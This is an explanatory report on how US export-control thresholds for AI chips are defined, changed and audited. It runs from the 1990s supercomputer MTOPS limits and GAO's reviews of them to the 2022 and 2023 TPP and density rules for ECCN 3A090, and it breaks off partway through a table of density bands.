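# Export-control thresholds for AI chips and model weights: how they are set, changed and checked

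## How an export-control threshold works and who can change it

Export controls are laws that require a seller to get the government's permission before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. The United States decides which advanced AI chips to control largely by their computing performance. A chip that reaches a set number, called an export-control threshold, needs a license for some destinations, and a slower chip often does not. Most thresholds appear in published regulations, though some have existed only in a letter to one company. Other thresholds determine how strictly officials judge a license application, and sellers on both sides of these thresholds have to apply.

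The US government was already using such thresholds in the 1990s, when it limited exports of supercomputers by their speed. Since October 2022 it has limited exports of AI chips, chiefly to China, using metrics designed for those chips. In January 2025 it also set a limit for AI models, based on the amount of computation used to train them. It never enforced that limit and withdrew it in November 2026.

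The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and administers these controls. Its rulebook, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), covers civilian items that also have military uses. Its legal authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). The EAR cover reexports and in-country transfers as well as exports from the United States. In a reexport, a controlled item moves from one foreign country to another. In an in-country transfer, it goes to a new user or is put to a new use within the same foreign country.

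### One chip, from data sheet to decision

Suppose a US seller has an order from China for Nvidia's H100, a data-center processor. The seller first classifies the chip. Each entry on the US control list has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), whose first digit gives the broad category, such as 3 for electronics or 4 for computers. ECCN 3A090 covers advanced AI chips and 4A090 the computers that contain them. Sellers usually classify their own products, but can ask BIS for a ruling when they are unsure.

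Whether a chip belongs in 3A090 depends mainly on its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the operation

A multiply-accumulate, the basic step of neural-network arithmetic, multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. The formula includes a factor of 2 because the industry counts this step as two operations. The H100 can perform 494.75 trillion multiply-accumulates a second on 16-bit numbers, or 989.5 trillion operations, so its score is 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. On 8-bit numbers it runs twice as fast, at 1,979 trillion operations a second, and its score is the same (1,979 × 8 = 15,832). The formula includes bit length so that a chip's score doesn't depend on which precision its maker chooses to quote. The calculation leaves out sparsity, a technique that speeds up the arithmetic by skipping zeros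 and doubles the rate Nvidia advertises. With sparsity, the H100 would score 31,664.

The H100's TPP of 15,832 is far above the limit of 4,800 that BIS wrote into 3A090 in 2023. TPP is based on the manufacturer's own performance claims, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out, so anyone with a data sheet can calculate it. The same article lists the same TPP for the H200, a later version of the H100 with faster memory. Regulators therefore can't distinguish the two chips with a limit on TPP alone, but they can with a limit on memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip moves data to and from its memory.

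The 3A090 entry also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the applicable area, in square millimeters, of the chip's die (the piece of silicon that carries the circuits). Roughly, only area made with an advanced manufacturing process counts. A chip with a TPP of 4,000 has a density of 5 if its die is 800 square millimeters and 10 if its die is 400. Density therefore helps identify small, efficient chips that a buyer could acquire in large numbers.

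Whether an item needs a license depends on its destination, buyer and use as well as its classification. An H100 bound for China, which is in the EAR's Country Group D:5 of arms-embargoed countries, needs a license. An H100 bound for Malaysia has needed one since November 19, 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect, unless the recipient is a company headquartered in the United States and BIS receives certain reports. These conditions appear in several parts of the EAR, which are not always consistent. In February 2025, BIS published a correction in the Federal Register (2025), the government's daily journal of rules, to fix an error in the license table in 3A090. The table had applied one requirement to everything "except 3A090.a," the paragraph for the most powerful chips, when that paragraph was what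 the requirement covered.

The seller next looks for a license exception, a standing permission to export a controlled item without an individual license if stated conditions are met. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024) split one such exception for advanced chips into two. Notified Advanced Computing requires exporters to notify BIS when they ship eligible chips to China. Advanced Computing Authorized lets companies ship eligible chips to some other countries, or transfer them within China, without notifying BIS.

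If no exception fits, the seller applies for a license. The application instructions in force in August 2026, which CustomsMobile reproduces, required applicants to state each item's aggregate TPP, the sum of the TPP of all its chips. A server with eight H100s has an aggregate TPP of 126,656. BIS now applies the same sum to whole data centers. The November 2026 rule has a threshold of 12,000,000, which takes at least 758 H100s to exceed.

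Commerce shares licensing decisions with other agencies. ECRA directs the President to rely on the secretaries of Commerce, Defense, State and Energy, the Director of National Intelligence, and other agency heads "as appropriate". It requires a licensing procedure that includes the appropriate agencies, and it endorses the one in Executive Order 12981 of 1995. Under that order, Commerce refers applications to State, Defense and Energy for recommendations. If the departments disagree, the case goes to an interagency body called the Operating Committee for Export Policy. The committee's chair, who is appointed by Commerce, ordinarily decides the case, but a department that objects can appeal to higher levels and ultimately to the President. For a few subjects, including jet-engine technology and "emerging or foundational technology", the U.S. Code allows the committee to decide by majority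 vote. Commerce must also consult these three departments earlier, about any classification that all four consider significant enough.

Congress wrote that licensing decisions should generally take 30 days, but it did not make this a binding deadline. Commerce must tell an applicant why it denied a license, but ECRA does not require it to explain an approval to anyone.

Officials judge a license application under a stated standard called the license review policy. The policy may be a presumption of denial, which the applicant must overcome to get a license, or case-by-case review, in which officials weigh each application on its merits. Until January 2026, applications to send an H100 to China faced a presumption of denial. A rule that BIS published in the Federal Register (2026) on January 15 moved chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second to case-by-case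 review, if the exporter meets a list of conditions. The H100 is below both limits. The change covers only exports from the United States, so the presumption of denial still applies if a distributor in a third country reexports the chip to a Chinese buyer.

### Six ways to move a limit

The published cutoff matters at one step of the H100's path through this system, and officials can change the outcome at nearly every other step. They can do so in six ways, which leave very different evidence.

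| Way of moving the limit | What happens | Public document |
|---|---|---|
| Change the number | The formula stays and the cutoff goes up or down | A rule in the Federal Register |
| Change the metric | BIS measures a different property of the chip | A rule in the Federal Register |
| Add an exception | The cutoff stays, but some exports above it need no license | A rule with the exception's terms; usually no list of its users |
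| Change the review policy | Sellers still apply, under a looser or stricter standard | A rule, if BIS makes the change by rule; no individual decisions |
| Send an is-informed letter | One company needs a license for items that it could ship freely before | None, unless someone discloses the letter |
| Reinterpret existing text | The words stay and BIS reads them differently | Sometimes: an advisory opinion, guidance, or the preamble of a later rule |

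A new number is the easiest change to follow, because an outsider can compare the old and new cutoffs and list the chips that fall between them. A new metric takes more work. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the first paragraph of 3A090 with two simpler ones. Nobody could express that change as a percentage, and anyone who wanted to know its effect had to recalculate chip by chip.

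Although the terms of license exceptions are published, the public can't see most of the exports made under them. When a company uses the Advanced Computing Authorized exception, even BIS receives no notice. The evidence is in the exporter's own records, which the EAR require it to keep for five years.

An is-informed letter is named after the regulations' wording, which requires a company to get a license once BIS has "informed" it of the requirement. The power is useful when officials learn of a risky shipment and cannot wait for a rule. BIS keeps writing this power into new controls. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that the November 2026 data-center control includes it. The letters can also cover more than a single shipment. Nvidia received one about its H20 chip, and Anthropic received one that named two AI models.

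Of the six, reinterpretation is the hardest to assign a date to. In January 2009 BIS issued an advisory opinion that selling computing power over a network was not subject to the EAR, and it repeated the view in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Its reasoning, quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), was that the provider ships no commodity, software or technology to the user. In October 2023 BIS barred exports of advanced chips to third countries when they were "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, without mentioning rented computing. In November 2026 BIS took the position that these words had, since 2023, covered chips in a foreign data center whose main user is such a company. The 2023 text did not change, so the date of the change depends on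 whether BIS is right. If it is, the limit has been the same since 2023 and many companies misread it for three years. If it is not, BIS changed the limit in 2026 and backdated the change.

A decision not to enforce a rule is a similar case. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, the January 2025 regulation that rationed chips by country, but it left the text in place until November 2026. The instructions on CustomsMobile from August 2026 still included directions for applicants on calculating TPP for a country with a "per-country TPP allocation".

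The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues the rules and letters that change a threshold, but other parts of government can make the decision. The BIS press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the November rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. ECRA does not name Treasury among the departments the President is to rely on, though the phrase about other agency heads could cover it. WilmerHale took the press release's wording as a sign that agencies were split over whether to issue the rule. Congress can also set or change a threshold by statute.

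### Two provisions of ECRA

Most federal agencies must publish a proposal and invite comments before changing a regulation, and people harmed by the final rule can ask a court to set it aside. Both safeguards come from the Administrative Procedure Act. Section 1762 of ECRA (50 U.S.C. 4821) removes both for export controls. With two narrow exceptions, it exempts functions under ECRA from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, which is codified in title 5 of the U.S. Code. The exempted sections include 553, which requires notice and comment, and the group from 701 to 706, which provides for judicial review.

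BIS uses this freedom routinely. The January 2026 rule was final when published, with no comment period. Because BIS had not proposed the rule first, it did not have to analyze the effect on small businesses, and it did not do so. The November 2026 rule was an interim final rule, which meant that it took effect at once and BIS accepted comments for 60 days afterwards. There is a reasonable argument for acting quickly, since proposing to restrict a chip in two months gives buyers a reason to buy it now, but that argument is weaker when a rule loosens a control.

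The Export Administration Act of 1979 had nearly the same exemption as ECRA, but the section of the U.S. Code that held it, *Administrative procedure and judicial review*, also stated Congress's intent that, "to the extent practicable", new controls should first appear as proposals with a meaningful chance to comment. Section 1762 of ECRA has no such statement. It does require the President to notify the Senate Banking and House Foreign Affairs committees before any amendment to the EAR, "with an explanation of the intent and rationale". On its wording, this duty covers only amendments to the regulations, so it does not apply to is-informed letters, which don't amend them.

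The list of exempted sections omits section 552, the Freedom of Information Act, so anyone can request export records under that act. But section 1761(h), codified at 50 U.S.C. 4820, exempts most of them from disclosure. The government must withhold information that it receives or obtains in connection with a license application, unless the Secretary of Commerce determines that release is "in the national interest". The protected material includes the application, the license, the decision and "information pertaining thereto". It also includes classification requests and BIS's answers, so the public has no right to see a BIS ruling that a new chip falls just below a threshold.

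The usual defense of this secrecy is that disclosing an application would reveal a company's customers, prices and plans to its competitors. That is a fair reason to protect a pending deal, but a weaker one for withholding a years-old license or the total number of chips the government has approved. Section 1761(h) does not distinguish between these cases. The official who can lift the secrecy also heads the department that grants the licenses. Companies may publish their own licenses and letters, and outsiders have often learned of a decision that way.

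Nothing in the section permits withholding information from Congress or its auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), and BIS must hand over records when the chair or senior minority member of a committee with jurisdiction asks for them. The committee may disclose confidential material only if the full committee determines that withholding it is contrary to the national interest, and GAO staff may disclose it only to Congress.

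Since August 2025, U.S. Congress' *Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act* (2025) has required Commerce to report every year to two committees on individual license applications, listing the applicant, the item and its ECCN, the end user, the estimated value and the decision. Everything in the report except the aggregate statistics is confidential. Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* notes that the committees could already have requested all of this information. The report has two gaps that matter for AI chips. It covers only buyers in Country Group D:5 that are also on one of two US restricted-party lists, so a license for H100s to an unlisted Chinese cloud company would not appear. It also doesn't have to give the reason for each decision.

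### Four questions for any change

As the law stands, an outsider can use four questions to tell whether a threshold change can be audited or has to be taken on trust. The same questions apply to a supercomputer limit from the 1990s and a chip rule from 2026.

A limit is fully public only if its number, formula and effective date are all published. A company's later disclosure of the number has some value, but until then the company was subject to a limit that its competitors and customers could not have known about.

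The government may give a reason for an export-control policy without giving one for the threshold figure. For example, BIS can explain at length why it wants to keep advanced computing away from China's military without explaining why it set the threshold at one value when half or twice that value would serve the same purpose. Without a reason for the figure, no one can judge later whether it is out of date.

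A usable exception record identifies who received a license, waiver or exclusion, what it was for, its terms and the reason it was granted. In export control, most such records exist, but they are secret under section 1761(h). If an exception requires no notice, there may be no central record.

Independent readers can often check where a chip falls relative to a published threshold by using the formula and the chip's data sheet. They can almost never check licenses, except for the committees and GAO, which can look only at what they know to ask for.

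## Supercomputer thresholds from the 1990s to 2006: changes that had to be justified to Congress

From November 1997, a President who wanted to raise the limit on computer exports to countries such as China and Russia had to send Congress a written justification and then wait before the new limit took effect. The justification had to cover three subjects, which made it more specific than the explanation of a new rule's "intent and rationale" that ECRA requires. GAO, then the General Accounting Office, reviewed the justifications and found them inadequate, but the Clinton and Bush administrations still raised the limits.

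### From an unpublished list to a published number

In 1984 the United States and Japan, the two main makers of supercomputers, agreed to coordinate their exports. For seven years they used a list of ten or so of the fastest machines. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995) describes how Commerce published no rules in this period and dealt informally with the few American manufacturers. The manufacturers came to see its decisions as arbitrary and suspected that Japanese companies faced a looser standard. A 1988 trade act required Commerce to publish a definition of a supercomputer. In February 1992, after a new agreement with Japan, Commerce published one in the Federal Register with a threshold of 195 MTOPS.

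MTOPS stands for millions of theoretical operations per second, the unit of a measure called composite theoretical performance. The formula combines the speeds of a computer's arithmetic units and, like today's TPP, adjusts for the length of the numbers they handle. It measures only the hardware, so two machines with the same score could run the same program at very different speeds. A machine with several processors gets a single combined score. Intel's Itanium processor scored 6,500 MTOPS, and a server with 32 of them scored about 190,000, a little less than 32 times as much.

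In January 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers by risk. Sellers needed no license for tier 1, mainly Western Europe and Japan, and could sell almost nothing to tier 4, which included Iran and North Korea. Tier 3 included China, Russia, India and Pakistan, and its limit was 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers and 2,000 for military buyers and weapons programs. The table shows the general supercomputer limit up to 1994 and the civilian limit for tier 3 after that.

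| Announced | Limit (MTOPS) | Notes |
|---|---|---|
| June 1991 | 195 | Published in February 1992 |
| December 1993 | 1,500 | In force from February 1994 |
| October 1995 | 7,000 | In force from January 1996; 2,000 for military buyers |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 for military buyers |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | In force from August 2000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | Separate military limit ended during 2000 |
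| January 2001 | 85,000 | Tiers 1 and 2 merged |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | In force from March 2002 |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold over the whole period, and five of the seven increases came between July 1999 and January 2002. Goodman and colleagues cite Federal Register notices for the first two limits. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) gives the 1996 figures, and GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) gives the last two. The 1999 and 2000 figures are from McLoughlin and Fergusson's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (2006), a report by Congress's research service.

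### Where a limit makes sense

Commerce and Defense commissioned the 1995 study from Stanford University to help them choose a new threshold. Goodman and colleagues reasoned that a limit can be justified only if three conditions hold: important military work requires a fast computer, hostile or risky countries are able to do that work, and governments can control who gets the machines. If all three hold, the limit should fall between two bounds.

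The lower bound is the performance that a country of concern can get regardless of the rules, either by building a machine itself or by buying one too common to track. Personal computers were plainly impossible to control, since manufacturers sold millions a year without knowing who used them. Traditional supercomputers, which cost tens of millions of dollars and had few buyers, were plainly controllable. Machines in between were judged by their size, ease of upgrading, number sold and number of resellers, among other things. A computer was also assumed to become uncontrollable about two years after its launch, when owners began replacing it and the manufacturer lost track of the old ones.

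The upper bound comes from military uses. Researchers asked people who did this work for the smallest computer they could use, then looked up its MTOPS score. These minimums tend to fall as software improves, while the lower bound rises. Once the lower bound passes the minimum for a task, export controls can no longer stop other countries from doing it. This had already happened with fighter design by 1995. McLoughlin and Fergusson repeat a Defense Science Board account that engineers designed the F-22, then the most advanced American fighter, on a Cray rated at 958 MTOPS.

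For example, the study put the lower bound for mid-1995 at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. Above that, one group of tasks, in weapons research and development, started at about 7,000. A second group, of operational tasks such as battlefield surveillance and defense against anti-ship missiles, started at about 10,000. A limit of 3,000 would have burdened sellers without denying anything to anyone. Limits of 5,000 and just under 7,000 would both have protected both groups of tasks, but American companies would have lost fewer sales under the higher limit. A limit of 9,000 would have protected only the operational tasks.

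The paper projected that the lower bound would reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. At 7,500, no limit could restrict the computing needed for the research tasks, and the sensible range would shrink to between 7,500 and 10,000. At 16,000, neither group of tasks could be controlled, and a limit would be worth having only if new military uses with higher requirements had appeared. The paper therefore recommended a review at least every twelve months.

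The administration's civilian limit of 7,000 fits this analysis, but its limit of 2,000 for military buyers was below the level that the study called uncontrollable. A limit that low might still have made computers more expensive or harder to get for military buyers, but officials could not explain the figure to GAO or produce a document that did. The civilian limit also stayed at 7,000 until July 1999, about two years after the lower bound was expected to overtake it. Goodman and Wolcott repeated the exercise with a new co-author in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998), which concluded that controls were still viable but much weaker, since few military uses now clearly met all three conditions.

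GAO didn't think the 1995 study could support the decision the administration based on it. In GAO's view, the study had no empirical evidence for its claims about which computers were uncontrollable. It did not estimate the cost of tracking the machines, and it said tracking might become difficult at anywhere from 200 units to several thousand. More seriously, all its military examples were American. Commerce and Defense had asked for an assessment of what countries of concern could do with these computers, but the study's principal author told GAO that the government didn't collect enough data for one. The upper bound therefore reflected the Pentagon's uses for fast computers, which may be a poor guide to China's. Scientists at the Energy Department's laboratories did have information on how countries of concern could use the computers to design nuclear weapons, but Commerce said this information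 played no part in the decision.

Commerce and GAO also disagreed about what "available" meant. GAO considered only foreign suppliers and found that tier 3 countries could not readily get computers above 2,000 MTOPS from them without restrictions. Commerce called that test an outdated Cold War concept and preferred to consider availability anywhere in the world, including resold American machines. Both could be right, since a country with no foreign supplier might still get an American computer through a reseller. But the claim that American machines reached tier 3 countries this way needed evidence, and GAO found that the Stanford study had simply presumed some leakage.

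### The 1998 act

Seventeen American computers reached a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory illegally, and in July 1998 an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty and received the maximum fine of $8.5 million. In 1997 a computer made by Sun Microsystems turned up at a Chinese military research institute in Changsha. The 1996 rule had let exporters decide whether a buyer was civilian, which they often could not know in China. Under the new limits, Commerce approved 42 licenses in fiscal 1997, down from 395 in fiscal 1995.

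For Congress, these cases were a reason to tighten the controls. The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 1998, which it passed in November 1997, required exporters to notify Commerce before they sold any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. Commerce, Defense, State and Energy then had ten days to object, and an objection from any of them meant that the sale needed a license. The President could raise the 2,000 figure, but only after reporting to Congress on three subjects:

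- how far computers between the old and new levels were available from other countries
- all the potential military uses of those computers
- the effect of those uses on US national security

The first subject is close to the Stanford study's lower bound and the second to its upper bound. The act didn't require Congress to approve the increase, which could take effect six months after the report.

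Congress shortened the wait in October 2000. McLoughlin and Fergusson describe a cut from 120 days to 60, though 120 days was the notice period for moving a country out of tier 3. The shorter wait evidently applied to new limits too, since the 2002 increase took effect 62 days after its announcement. The change made it much harder to check a justification before a new limit took effect. GAO published its review of the increase announced in July 1999 that November, while the six-month wait was still running. Its review of the January 2002 increase took from February to July and appeared in August, five months after the new limit took effect.

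The act also required Commerce to verify, after shipment, every computer above 2,000 MTOPS that went to a tier 3 country. Officials visited the buyer to confirm that the computer was there. They could not tell how it was being used, and staff at the Energy Department's laboratories told GAO that a user could easily hide this. China allowed no visits until it agreed to them in June 1998, and afterwards it decided when they took place. By January 2002, more than 700 checks in China were outstanding. The official in charge of enforcement said that some of the backlog involved computers too slow to still need controls, a fair point given that checks were required for anything above 2,000 MTOPS. He also said that China had refused access to advanced computers with potential military uses.

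### One justification in detail

GAO's 2002 review shows most clearly how an administration could meet the duty to report without giving much of a reason. The Bush administration justified raising the threshold from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS by saying that servers with 32 Itanium processors would be widely available by early 2002. It named ten companies that would be making them. GAO contacted all ten and found that only Unisys was making them in May 2002. Some of the others expected to start in 2003 or later, and some had no plans to.

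The forecast came from the industry. In August 2001 the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports, a group of computer companies and trade associations, asked Commerce in a letter to raise the limit. One of the coalition's two chairmen was the director of government affairs at Unisys. Industry representatives told Defense officials that 32-processor servers would flood the market, that China was the important long-term market, and that foreign competitors would capture it if the limit stayed where it was. Commerce told GAO in writing that the letter was not the only cause of the change, and pointed to pressure from other governments for looser controls. But the Commerce and Defense officials who prepared the justification confirmed to GAO that the letter had prompted it.

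Commerce could have tested the forecast with a foreign availability assessment, the EAR procedure for checking whether buyers can get a comparable item elsewhere. Officials told GAO that they hadn't done one because industry had already made its case informally, and senior officials said that the department lacked the resources. Commerce officials instead met with industry and other agencies and looked at manufacturers' websites. There was little sign of urgent demand in Commerce's records. In 2001 it received 16 license applications for computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS and approved 15, six of them for China.

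The administration wrote even less about military uses. Computers at or below 190,000 MTOPS could meet 98 percent of the Defense Department's own computing needs, according to the department's figures, so the new limit decontrolled nearly everything that the US military itself used. Defense officials told GAO that the administration based the limit on the market and on what it thought it could control, not on military uses. In the Stanford study's terms, the administration used only the lower bound to set the limit, and it estimated that bound from servers that nine of the ten companies weren't making.

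On national security, the justification said that the computers would be of little value to countries without experience in using them. It didn't discuss China and Russia, although the executive branch had told Congress in two reports in 2000 that both countries had that experience. A 2001 study for the Energy Department had found that computers of 10,000 MTOPS or more would be of significant use to China's nuclear weapons designers.

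Commerce replied that it had done a thorough review, including a worldwide market analysis, but it gave GAO no document to show this. Defense said it was studying computer controls, but the study had no deadline or formal terms of reference. State admitted gaps in the justification but thought the conclusion was right. The National Security Council, which had coordinated the decision, declined to discuss it.

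Commerce also denied that the limit had gone up. It said the American threshold was still consistent with the international limit of 28,000 MTOPS under the Wassenaar Arrangement, a forum of 33 countries that coordinate their export controls. It added that a license exception now covered computers up to 190,000 MTOPS. GAO answered, correctly, that the practical effect was the same, since nobody needed a license below 190,000.

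GAO had made similar criticisms before. Its witness, Susan Westin, told a Senate hearing in March 2001 that the Clinton administration had made its last increase without addressing all the military uses of computers at the new level or their effect on national security, according to LinuxSecurity's *GAO knocks computer export controls*. GAO had recommended fuller assessments each time, but the departments had not carried them out. In 2002 GAO suggested instead that Congress consider making full compliance a condition of any further increase. The act's weakness was that it required a report on three subjects but set no consequence for leaving two of them out.

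### Clustering and the case against any limit

State was confident in the decision because of clustering, which means linking many ordinary computers to work on one problem. The limits applied to single machines, so thirty computers with one Itanium each would have had a combined score of about 195,000 MTOPS without any of them needing a license. Critics inside and outside the industry argued that this made the limits futile. State added that US nuclear weapons laboratories were moving to clusters, and that some of the countries subject to the limits might be among the best at building them.

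Defense Department officials disagreed about whether clusters had made all the controls ineffective. Two offices, one for science and technology and one for technology security policy, thought they had. The Defense Intelligence Agency and the agency that reviewed technology exports thought that countries of concern still faced serious obstacles. An October 2001 Defense Department study found that clusters did not match the overall performance of the machines that American companies sold, and advised against using clusters as a reason to decontrol all high-performance computers.

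In *Export Controls* (2000), GAO called the control system ineffective because it could not prevent clustering, and Commerce quoted this finding back to GAO in 2002. GAO replied that clusters were slower and harder to run than a single large machine, and that a higher limit spared countries of concern this trouble. The two views are compatible, because a control that no longer denies a capability may still delay it or make it more expensive. Whether that is worth the lost sales depends on how large the delay is. The obvious place for the administration to estimate the delay was its justification to Congress, but it wrote there only that a later review would assess the effect of clustering.

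The industry correctly predicted the direction of the technology but expected the change too soon. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, most new desktop computers scored between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS by 2004, so an ordinary shop-bought computer could exceed the 1996 civilian limit. The industry had less success in getting the 1998 act repealed. In May 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing the act's computer provisions.

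### A new metric

By then almost nobody defended MTOPS as a good measure of a computer's performance. GAO, the Defense Science Board and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, had all called for its removal in reports in 2000 and 2001. But Congress had written the unit into the 1998 act, and Commerce said it could not replace or eliminate MTOPS unless the law changed. When the European Union proposed in 2001 that the Wassenaar countries drop MTOPS for these computers, the United States refused, partly for that reason.

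There was also no agreement on what should replace MTOPS. State told GAO in 2002 that a measure based on adjusted floating-point speed had the same problems as MTOPS, would favor some vendors over others, and would be unacceptable to the Wassenaar countries. In December 2005 those countries adopted such a measure, called adjusted peak performance, reportedly with help from the US government and industry. The United States moved to it in 2006. In January of that year, McLoughlin and Fergusson wrote that the change might need approval from Congress because the reporting duty was still defined in MTOPS.

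Adjusted peak performance is the peak rate at which a computer adds and multiplies floating-point numbers of 64 bits or more, adjusted by a weight for the type of processor. Its unit is the weighted teraflop, a trillion such operations per second. Scientific simulation, including nuclear weapons design, relies on numbers this long. The measure excludes arithmetic on shorter numbers, which is most of what an AI chip does.

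## The 2022 and 2023 chip thresholds: how a metric failed and was replaced

In October 2022 BIS added a limit designed for AI chips to the US control list, and kept using adjusted peak performance for computers. A chip needed a license under the new limit only if it reached both of two thresholds. About a month later Nvidia was offering Chinese customers a chip that reached only one, and within a year BIS had rewritten the limit.

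### A test with two parts

The Bureau of Industry and Security created ECCN 3A090 in a rule that it released on October 7, 2022, and the entry took effect two weeks later. It covered a chip that met both of these conditions:

- its operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by their bit length came to 4,800 or more
- it could exchange data with other chips, apart from its working memory, at 600 gigabytes per second or more, counting all its inputs and outputs in both directions

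The first condition measured nearly the same thing as today's TPP, with a looser definition. BIS gave the example of a chip that performs 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. The second condition measured interconnect bandwidth.

BIS wanted to stop China from using advanced computing to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, speed up military decisions and run mass surveillance. None of these aims implies a particular threshold or the use of two tests, but there is a plausible technical reason to test both arithmetic speed and link speed. Companies train large AI models on thousands of chips that must keep exchanging intermediate results, so a fast chip with slow links spends part of its time waiting. Gaming cards tend to have fast arithmetic and slow links. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card released the same month, scored about 5,285 on the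 first test, but the rule did not restrict it because its only connection ran at 64 gigabytes per second.

Both figures are also very close to the specifications of Nvidia's A100, a data-center chip from 2020 that scored 4,992 and had links of exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

A chip that met both conditions needed a license for China, and BIS reviewed most applications under a presumption of denial. Exporters also needed a license for items they knew were going into a Chinese "supercomputer", which BIS defined as a system capable of 100 petaflops (100,000 trillion operations a second) on 64-bit numbers, or 200 petaflops on 32-bit numbers, within 41,600 cubic feet. Unlike the 1990s limits, this rule gave BIS some protection against clusters of uncontrolled chips, but it depended on what the seller knew. One commenter pointed out that a Chinese operator could install a smaller system and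 upgrade it past the limit later. BIS answered that it did not expect sellers to collect statements from every computer user in China, only to evaluate the information that reached them in the normal course of business (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023).

### The A800 and H800

The control covered only chips that met both conditions, so a manufacturer could avoid it by keeping a chip below either threshold. Getting the H100 below 4,800 would have meant giving up 70 percent of its processing performance. Nvidia instead slowed the chip's links to below 600 gigabytes per second, which left its processing performance intact. The A800, a version of the A100 for China, appeared in November 2022, and the H800, a version of the H100, followed in 2023.

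| Chip | Processing score | Nvidia's chip-to-chip link (GB/s) | License for China under the 2022 test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | Yes |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | No |

The 2022 test counted all of a chip's connections, so these figures must also include the link to the host computer. That link adds 64 gigabytes per second on the A800 and 128 on the H800, for totals of 464 and 528, both still below 600.

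The slower links made no difference to jobs that fit on one chip. They slowed training across many chips, but engineers can recover some of the lost speed by having chips calculate while data moves between them. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

BIS came to a similar view of such chips. In the preamble to its October 2023 rule, it wrote that it had learned that additional chips, which it did not name in that passage, could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to the ones it controlled. The choice of metric had left the A800 outside the control for about a year by the time the new rule took effect on November 17, 2023. That was longer than the six-month delay that BIS, defending the speed of its first rule in the same preamble, said would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment and parts.

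### What commenters asked for and what BIS changed

BIS received 43 comments on the 2022 rule and sorted them into 78 topics. Most of the comments about 3A090 asked for help with the calculation. Commenters wanted a formula, a definition of "operation", and guidance on programmable chips, which have no fixed calculating speed until someone configures them. One asked whether "bit-manipulation operations" covered any kind of data processing, including the work of an internet router. BIS said it had not meant to control telecommunications equipment. Another asked how the new limit related to adjusted peak performance, since some computers could exceed both. BIS replied that adjusted peak performance describes several chips together, while 3A090 describes a single chip.

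The requests for a formula were reasonable, because the 2022 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave four ways to reach the figure of 4,800. They covered ordinary digital processors, "primitive computational units", analog units, and combinations of these. A primitive unit counted as performing 2N − 1 operations each time it updated an output from N inputs. Read literally, this counts a multiply-accumulate with three inputs as five operations, while the industry counts it as two. BIS considered publishing a practitioner's guide, but decided with its industry advisory committee to simplify the entry itself. The simplified entry used TPP, which counts only multiply-accumulates.

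According to BIS's summary, none of the comments on 3A090 asked the agency to drop the interconnect test or add a measure of density. One asked for a more exact definition of the interconnect rate. BIS answered that it "retains this parameter in the revised ECCN 3A090", but the revised entry has no such parameter. Its removal was the most important change in the rule. National Law Review's *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying and Reinforcing the Restrictions* (2023), a law firm's summary from the day of the rule's release, correctly reports that BIS removed it. BIS's reply may be left over from an earlier draft. A similar transfer rate, set at 150 gigabytes per second, remains in 3A991.p, a neighboring entry for less powerful chips.

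The reason for dropping the interconnect test has to be inferred. If chips below the old limits differed from controlled ones only in their links, yet could train AI models nearly as well, then link speed was a poor test of which chips to control. BIS said more directly that it added performance density to stop buyers from "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips" that would together equal the restricted ones.

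A limit of 4,800 on TPP alone was enough to cover the A800 and H800. The density threshold was meant to prevent the next workaround. Without it, a manufacturer could have made small chips with a TPP just under 4,800, and four of them together would have had a higher TPP than an H100.

BIS still treated links between chips as relevant. It asked for public comments on exempting products whose hardware would prevent buyers from combining them in large numbers. In its example, up to 256 AI chips could communicate freely with each other, but the hardware would cap the group's data exchange with the outside at 1 gigabyte per second in at least one direction. The A800's link was 400 times as fast. This suggests that the 2022 test might have failed because its interconnect limit was too high and Nvidia could meet it without losing much, rather than because interconnect was the wrong thing to measure.

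### The density bands

The 2023 entry has two paragraphs. 3A090.a covers the most powerful chips, and 3A090.b covers less powerful ones that a well-resourced buyer could still use to train large AI systems. A chip falls under a paragraph if it meets either of that paragraph's tests.

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a, first test | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a, second test | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
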